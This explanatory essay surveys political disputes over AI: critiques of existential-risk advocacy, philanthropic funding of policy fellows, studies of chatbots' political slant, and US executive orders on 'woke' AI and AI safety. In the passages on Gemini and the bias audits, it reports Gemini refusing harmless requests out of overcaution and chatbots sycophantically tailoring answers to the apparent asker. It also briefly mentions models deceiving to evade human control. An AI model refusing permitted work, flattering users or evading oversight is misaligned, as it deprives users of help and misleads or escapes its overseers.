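Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Huxley's politics have no bearing on whether people can keep control of a very capable machine. But a concept's origins can affect the values built into it. Torres points out that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms. Someone who does not want a posthuman future has good reason to reject a definition that treats the loss of that future as a catastrophe, but can still object to human extinction.

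*Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) makes a similar distinction, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who separated a general concept, such as justice, from particular conceptions of it. The ideas Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception of AI safety, which assigns AGI a special place in human history. Critics can reject that conception without rejecting the general concept of AI safety.

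Another dispute is over how likely a disaster must be to deserve attention. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Gebru recalls a cruder version from someone who had just been to an effective altruism conference and told her that even a minuscule chance of extinction outweighed everything else because so many people might live in the future. She found this ridiculous, and many people would agree, since the same reasoning could justify almost any spending on almost any imagined threat. But the case for concern does not depend on minuscule probabilities. In an often-cited survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as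 extinction at 5 percent. Such answers are guesses rather than direct measurements, but a risk of that size would matter greatly to people alive today.

The people who express concern are also more varied than the acronym suggests. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were among them, which fits the suspicion that such warnings benefit the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, also signed. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a thread on the effective altruists' forum, was pleased that the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang had signed. Their support is hard to explain by shared roots in transhumanism, though it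 does not make the statement true.

Bristow and colleagues go further and deny that there are two camps, describing "Ethics" and "Alignment" as stereotypes. People differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and over whether to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future ones, or those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But people close to either stereotype tend to think that companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same policies. Views on open models, the concentration of power and the pace of progress do not follow this division. Some people on the left take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and some on the right dismiss it, which Bristow and colleagues interpret as a sign that the dispute had not become fully partisan.

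The paper also concedes a good deal to the left. It accepts that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, helps it recruit staff and attract investors, and may encourage rules that burden smaller rivals. Well-meaning academics can therefore end up serving corporate interests. The paper's claims about hostility between the groups are harder to check because it withholds some references to protect individuals.

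### Billionaire-funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for business readers. Three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, prepare AI legislation each had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about LLaMA that June. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would lead Congress to focus on distant dangers instead of rules that would restrain companies now.

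Open Philanthropy's public grants database confirms the payments. It lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 group and names all fifteen fellows and their hosts. Five worked in government and ten at think tanks and other non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The public listing makes Lazzaro's word "covertly" too strong, although some people who dealt with the fellows may not have known who paid them. A 1970 federal law permits such arrangements. For comparison, Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 across all issues, including AI.

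Lazzaro writes that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", but her evidence is where they worked, and she names no provision that a fellow added or removed. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme and then turned it into the independent Horizon Institute for Public Service, answered the charge in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. His answer does not fully address how fellows were selected. A programme can shape policy without giving orders if it mostly chooses people who already share its donors' worries. A survey of the fellows' views before their placements could test whether this happened.

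Zwetsloot also said that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of sources. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $30 million in gifts from 2022 to 2024. Of that, about $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Another $17 million came through three organisations that mostly pass on other people's donations and don't have to name the donors, so the public record cannot show how far Horizon has reduced its dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna.

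The charge soon appealed to people with very different politics. The conservative Washington Examiner made it in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and opponents of California's SB 1047 also attacked effective altruism. By late 2025, OpenAI was using a similar argument against a journalist, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). After NBC News reported the company's legal threats to non-profits that criticised it, OpenAI complained privately that the Tarbell Center, which paid the reporter, took money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC added a disclosure, which readers deserved. The funding did not make the report false, and Tani describes OpenAI as frustrated about who paid for the reporting.

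### AI Now on governments and industry

The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in the technology industry, criticises the results of safety advocacy more than the beliefs behind it. In its account, existential risk dominated debate in 2023 and often drew attention away from the material harms that companies were causing. Governments responded with voluntary schemes. The American and British safety institutes developed tests with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, which tied officials more closely to the industry they were supposed to oversee. Within fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was "essential", Altman was lobbying against a modest safety measure.

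The agreements and the lobbying are on the record, and the claim does not depend on anyone's membership of a movement. Their interpretation is less clear. Congress had passed no law compelling companies to give the government access to closed models, so the government needed their cooperation to test those models before release. AI Now's own account also complicates its argument. Its researchers recount that much of the industry fought SB 1047, a binding safety bill, "with all their might", which companies had little reason to do if safety concerns merely served them. AI Now also praises President Biden's 2023 order on AI for its rules on the government's own use of AI, so attention to extreme risks had not pushed present harms out of policy altogether.

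Scholars writing about the global South also criticize the focus on existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on this risk encourages investment in AI while leaving poorer countries to bear the harms. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya as a harm that predates today's chatbots. The paper questions who decided that existential risk should come first, though it does not dismiss the risk itself.

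### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

All these critics suspect that focusing on extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, balancing the samples by ideology and gender. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included every question.

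As intended, the existential headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The last column gives the p-value corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

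| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one rating fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

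The critics, however, were mostly worried about legislators' time, research money and newspaper space, and the experiments measured none of these. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a committee with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, sign a petition or judge policies, but their main article does not report those results. A single session also cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, nevertheless treated the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

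At least one pledge offers some evidence against a simple trade-off between funding for extinction risk and funding for AI's other harms. In November 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, democracy and workers. They might have given more or less without the publicity.

### Openness and corporate power

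Critics on the left who agreed that corporate power was the problem did not share a position on open models. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued for openness in a joint statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British AI Safety Summit. Its signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said that closed ones can be abused too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power further.

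"Open (For Business)", a paper by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, had already challenged that hope in August 2023. A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Whittaker had co-founded AI Now, and West helped to run it. They accepted that the most open projects let outsiders examine, reuse and extend a system, but pointed out that "open" was also used for restricted models such as Meta's. They argued that even full openness would leave a few companies in control of the computing power, data and labour needed to build large models. Meta and Google also created the most popular software for developing AI, so outsiders who improve on open work often strengthen those companies' position. Companies could also use the word "open" to seek exemptions from regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed Mozilla's statement.

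The two arguments are largely compatible because they concern different stages. Open weights give people more control over how they use an existing model, but do little to help anyone without a great deal of money train the next one. Licences, published data and the ownership of computing power can all be examined, so the dispute can be assessed without judging anyone's motives. The reply to the pause letter called for companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which a law could require whether or not they release their weights. Neither Mozilla's argument nor the reply to it establishes how much risk a particular release adds.

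## Complaints about "woke" chatbots and the 2025 federal order

While critics on the left attacked the companies that build AI, many conservatives complained about what the companies' chatbots wrote. They called the chatbots "woke", and in July 2025 President Trump used the word in the title of an executive order. Researchers have tested many times whether the leading chatbots favour the left, as the label implies.

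### From ChatGPT to the Gemini images

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it had more than 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Brookings. People began testing it for political bias almost immediately. David Rozado, a researcher who has since run many such tests, published his first results in a blog post that December. In early 2023, conservatives circulated screenshots in which ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump. Anyone could check this complaint by entering the same two requests, but a single screenshot is weak evidence because a chatbot may answer the same request differently each time.

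The best-known case came a year later, at the start of February 2024, when Google let users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that some users who asked for historical scenes got Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers. The app also apparently refused to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* said the app often downplayed or even ignored white people. Google turned off the generation of pictures of people on 22 February.

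Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the faults of earlier image generators, such as making violent or sexual pictures. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

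This account confirms the critics' main point, that Google had deliberately adjusted how its product showed race and that the adjustment made some pictures inaccurate. It does not support the motive Elon Musk alleged when he accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (Eastern Mirror, 2024).

Many on the right went further and treated the pictures as evidence about AI safety work in general. This was easy to do because companies used the word "guardrails" both for settings like Gemini's and for refusals to help with weapons. But Gemini's failure was weak evidence about those refusals, and haste was one of its causes. Retraining a model to be accurate takes many months and a lot of money, so companies hurrying to sell their products added what Axios called "patchy fixes" instead. Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google turned the feature back on. People who work on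 AI safety usually ask for such testing before a release, so the episode could equally have been used to argue for their work.

### Musk's account of safety

Musk had been making a related argument since ChatGPT's first weeks, when he wrote that it was dangerous to train an AI to be "woke", which he equated with lying. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a truth-seeking AI. He thought this might be the best path to safety, because an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, whom he considered an interesting part of it. At a Milken Institute event in 2024 he said that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect. Axios described this as an effort to rebrand AI safety as the removal of limits that companies had added to prevent racist or antisemitic output.

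Musk did not dismiss the danger of extinction, since he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His argument also relates to deception by capable models, a real concern of AI control researchers. Rewarding a model for saying things that its other training contradicts could conceivably make deception more likely. But truthfulness is only part of safety. An honest chatbot that gave accurate instructions for making a biological weapon would be dangerous. A ban on lying also does not require a company to drop its limits on insults.

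Musk's chatbot, Grok, gives some idea of how the approach works in practice. His company xAI markets it as a truth-seeking alternative to its rivals. Merve Hickok, who leads the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists several of Grok's failures in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). Grok produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. In May 2025, xAI blamed the South African claims on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X, in July 2025, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

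These outputs fail Musk's own test because they were false as well as offensive. As with the Gemini pictures, someone at the company had adjusted the chatbot with a particular subject in mind, and it then produced falsehoods on that subject. Removing limits that one side considers political does not by itself make a model more accurate.

### Questionnaires and their critics

Most early studies of political slant gave chatbots questionnaires written for people. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a study that compared nine language models' answers to nearly 1,500 Pew Research Center questions with Americans' answers. The study found that leading models answered most like educated liberals. Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 models in 2024, and most answers fell left of centre. In 2025 he combined four methods into a single ranking of bias. *Can Commercial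 LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises his work and a study of 43 models, 76 percent of which preferred the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race.

The main objection to such tests is that they make a model take a position it would not otherwise take. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, with no neutral option. Ten of twelve earlier studies that used the quiz on language models had ordered the models to pick an answer.

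When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, all ten models they tested often failed to choose, and three of the four GPT models never chose. In a sample of these non-answers, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view", and it contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 propositions. Rewording the question could move a model further across the quiz's chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Some of the other quizzes in use have even weaker credentials, including one Rozado used from a website that also tells visitors which Greek god they most resemble.

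The objection weakens the exact scores more than the general direction. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested for this purpose stayed on the economically left-wing, socially libertarian part of the chart under all ten wordings. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used a test that places a model near the centre if it picks answers by format regardless of content. Larger models still tended to land on the libertarian left, though the study warns against treating this as proof that every model has a stable ideology. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) replaced quizzes with real parliamentary motions and asked models how they would vote. The models came out left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

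A newer objection concerns who seems to be asking. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning that they adapt their answers to what the user appears to believe. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put questions to six leading models and varied only how the asker introduced himself or herself. They then compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, the answers were closer to the Democrats' on the following shares of questions, depending on the introduction:

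| Introduction | Share closer to Democrats, across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models what answer an unidentified asker wanted, and 75 percent of the time the models chose the option that Democrats prefer. In a separate test, the models nearly always described that person as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how models adapt their answers to a questioner they take to be liberal.

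The researchers acknowledge that the lean is real. Chatbots still give answers closer to those of Democrats when a user reveals nothing about their politics, at least in a survey format. The models shift further to the right than to the left partly because they start on the left and have more room to move right. But the experiment shows that they do not press the same progressive opinions on everyone.

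### What readers perceive and what companies report

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge the models' answers instead of using quizzes. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the replies. On 18 of the questions, users saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, which suggests that the result reflects more than conservative grievance.

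Readers' perceptions are an imperfect measure of bias, because readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. The three researchers reduced this problem by choosing mostly questions of value, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted and trusted them more. But Hall warned that neutrality is "not a panacea", because on some questions the facts or a principle should matter more than how slanted an answer seems.

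OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests in late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025), it explains that one of its models then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
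- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is very biased, the worst older model scored 0.138, and the new GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias, but most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and computer code, where politics seldom arises, so that figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

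*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models help both political sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for essays defending each party's healthcare policy. A grader compared the depth and quality of the replies in each pair. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, slightly below the models from Google and xAI. Meta's Llama 4 came last with 66 percent. One problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, although OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Another is that Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, but ran those from OpenAI and Google without one. Anthropic says that system prompts can appreciably affect the result.

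In June 2026 the *Washington Post* ran a test modelled on the work of Westwood and his colleagues, and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only right-leaning positions just once. The three tests rank the same companies differently:

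| Test | Measure | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues, 2025 | Slant perceived by readers | Strongest left slant | Indistinguishable from neutral | Second-strongest left slant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Equal help for both sides | 89% | 97% | 96% |
| Schaul, 2026 | Arguments given in each answer | Nearly all left only | Both sides in over 90% | Left more often than right |

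Differences in what the tests asked explain the apparent contradiction in Grok's results. Anthropic's requests told the model which side the user wanted help with, while the other two tests mostly asked open questions. A chatbot can write an excellent conservative essay on request and still lean left when asked whether the country should keep the death penalty. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment supports this distinction. Claude's results show a similar difference. In the *Post*'s test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning views 43 percent of the time, gave both sides 47 percent of the time and never gave only right-leaning views, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒.

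The factual premise of the complaint is largely accurate for chatbots' default answers. Different methods show a slant in the same direction, Democrats perceive it too, and the answers of Grok, whose owner campaigns against "woke" AI, also have it. Google's results suggest that a company can avoid most of it.

### Where the lean comes from

Calling a chatbot "woke" usually implies that someone gave it a political slant on purpose. Slant could enter at either of the two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. In post-training, the developer shapes its behaviour with example answers and ratings of its replies.

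*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the published training data of three families of open models. Few documents were political, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models (r = 0.88), and most models already showed these stances after pretraining. A correlation over eight issues does not prove cause, and the largest commercial developers do not publish their data. Still, the training data could explain the models' left lean without anyone having intended it.

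Other evidence points to post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training and found bias for or against particular countries only afterward. Bias between left and right may well arise differently. The effects of pretraining and post-training are also hard to separate. Developers often guide post-training with a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces the biases of reward models to the pretraining of the models they were built from.

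Researchers know less about the people who rate answers. Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, which may help explain why chatbots are sycophantic. But none of these studies both measures the raters' politics and tracks their effect on a finished chatbot.

Company policy clearly produced the Gemini pictures. It can also reduce a political lean, whatever its source, as instructions to be neutral have done. Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. A company that knows about a lean and leaves it alone is therefore making a choice, but not the same one as programming an ideology into the product. The difference matters because the federal order forbids developers to encode partisan judgements "intentionally".

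### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025, six months after he repealed President Biden's AI order. Trump's order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and an "existential threat to reliable AI", which echoes the language of existential risk.

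The order gives three examples, without naming any product. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. "Another AI model" would not produce images celebrating white people's achievements, though it did so for other races. The third example is a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is recognisably Gemini, and the second matches a Fox Business report about Gemini, so the order may present one product's failures as a pattern across several. None of the examples comes from the studies of slant, which would have supported the order's case better.

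Trump did not try to regulate chatbots sold to the public, and the order states that the government should be hesitant to do so. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory.
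- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The neutrality principle ends with a wide exception, under which a vendor can satisfy it by being open about a model's ideological judgements, for example by disclosing its system prompt or test results. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke the rules and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

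The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request from a vendor, at minimum, its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, materials for users, and a way for users to report biased output. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

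Under Vought's guidance, agencies do not have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, although they should check these models against the two principles before using them. For national security systems, the guidance only encourages agencies to follow the principles as far as practicable.

### Enforcement

Since then, agencies have mostly been writing contract language. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a clause that would require vendors to prove compliance and submit to government testing, with contract termination as a possible penalty. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, objected that the standards were vague. As 商傳媒 reported in August 2026, the group argued that language models give probable answers and cannot be perfectly accurate,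 and it asked the agency to require only "commercially reasonable" efforts. The order told the budget office to take account of technical limits, so it does not demand perfection. But a company could still lose a contract over how an official interprets "truthful", so it is understandable that vendors want a clearer test.

On 20 October 2026, fifteen months after Trump signed the order, a Pentagon official sent purchasing staff a memo with templates for writing the principles into contracts. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo calls compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to its own purchases.

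Hickok considers the principles good aims but their enforcement weak. Vendors evaluate their own models, the guidance sets no minimum level of detail for the documents they supply, and users' complaints usually go to the vendor instead of the government. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most large developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency.

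Grok was also the obvious first test of the order. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, warned the budget office that Grok's claims about South Africa and the Holocaust broke the requirement of neutrality and objectivity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok wrote that by March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was still expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Government versions of Grok may behave differently from the public one, but outsiders cannot tell because the government has not published its tests. The administration's later dispute with Anthropic, which Trump also called "woke", was over the company's limits on military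 use, not any measured slant.

### The objection that the order imposes a viewpoint

Critics argue that the order against ideological bias is itself ideological. The strongest evidence is the order's definition of DEI. Almost anyone would object to a chatbot that did some of what it lists, such as suppressing facts about race or discriminating by sex. But the list also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, which scholars study and dispute. The order names no conservative or nationalist idea as a dogma. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation called the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning" in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (CBCF, 2025).

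If a federal employee asks a chatbot why Black families have less wealth on average than white ones, a truthful answer would mention that many researchers cite systemic racism, along with the objections to that explanation. The order probably permits this answer, because it forbids manipulating answers in favour of a dogma but not describing one. A vendor's lawyers might still prefer a model that left out systemic racism, since their company would pay if an official disagreed. That caution would make the chatbot less truthful even without government censorship.

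Hall, whose research found the left-leaning slant, shares part of this worry. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, he observes that the administration has not explained what counts as ideological bias, how to measure it, or what would keep the policy from becoming censorship. He also notes that without better tools, technology executives decide the politics of their models by themselves. Marc Andreessen warned in 2023 that officials would turn any framework for restricting AI output against whatever they disliked. The order gives them such a framework, though only for AI that the government buys.

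Defenders of the order can reply that every buyer sets specifications, and that a tax office has good reason to want software without political opinions. Companies can still sell any chatbot they like to everyone else. But the order would affect those other customers too if companies adjusted the model everyone uses instead of building a separate version for the government. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, describes the new purchasing rules and public accusations of bias as pressures on the whole industry. *Fortune* corrected an early version of the article because Anthropic had been training for even-handedness since more than a year before the order.

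Vought's guidance softens the order's neutrality principle by leaving out the words "such as DEI", so its version names no particular ideology. The new wording looks fairer, but it also makes it easier for another administration to apply the same contract terms to dogmas it chooses. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

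## Biden's AI order, its repeal and the renamed safety institutes

Conservative complaints about "woke" chatbots were mostly about companies. A parallel complaint about the government began with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order combined measures against AI-assisted biological weapons and racial discrimination, and many Republicans came to see all of it as a progressive project. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, and his administration has since twice renamed the federal office that tests models. Yet in 2026 he asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release, which Biden's order had not asked them to do.

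### Weapons, civil rights and open weights in one order

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is 36 pages long and lists eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the fourth is "equity and civil rights". Most of the detailed instructions on these two subjects are in separate sections.

The safety section concerns "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order gives three examples: such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or use deception to evade human control. Researchers on AI control worry mainly about the last of these.

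Companies building such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security measures for the weights, and their results in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if its data were mainly biological sequences. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He also ordered studies of AI and biological weapons, and a scheme to encourage sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

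In the order's civil rights section, Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing discrimination law and to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on fair hiring with AI, and Biden encouraged housing regulators to have lenders check their models for bias. These instructions applied to agencies and, through them, to employers, landlords and lenders, and none governed what an AI company's chatbot should write.

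The two subjects overlapped in the order's definition of red-teaming, which includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that testers might look for, so a company's report could have covered bias as well as weapons. But until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report only on tests for specific dangers, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

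NIST housed the new U.S. AI Safety Institute and had also written the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. Biden's order told NIST to extend the framework to generative AI. The framework sorts AI bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds, and it suggests that companies consult environmental and advocacy groups, among many others, about the trade-offs of using AI. After the 2024 election, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, criticized the framework in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* as typical of a Democratic habit of attaching every cause to every policy, which he called "everything is everything". He added that some state laws and bills treated the voluntary framework as a minimum standard for compliance.

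Ball thought extreme risks deserved serious study, and said this habit had "polarized a huge swath of Republicans against AI safety", to the point that some wanted to abolish the institute. He cited no poll or vote as evidence, but his account fits the pattern in the states, where Republican support for AI bills fell once racial bias became the stated problem. He also complained that Vice President Harris had called deepfakes and facial recognition "existential" threats, which blurred a distinction that people worried about human extinction had tried to keep clear.

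Biden's order was neutral on open weights. It described "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of a model's safeguards, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report on 30 July 2024. The NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open models and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the most capable models, evaluate it, and be ready to act.

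The NTIA's report covered sexual deepfakes and discrimination as well as weapons, so it too combined social harms with security risks. But its advice was close to what many defenders of open models wanted, at least for the time being. The report was the Biden administration's main document on open release, and it contradicts the claim that officials were determined to stop it.

### The Republican case against the order

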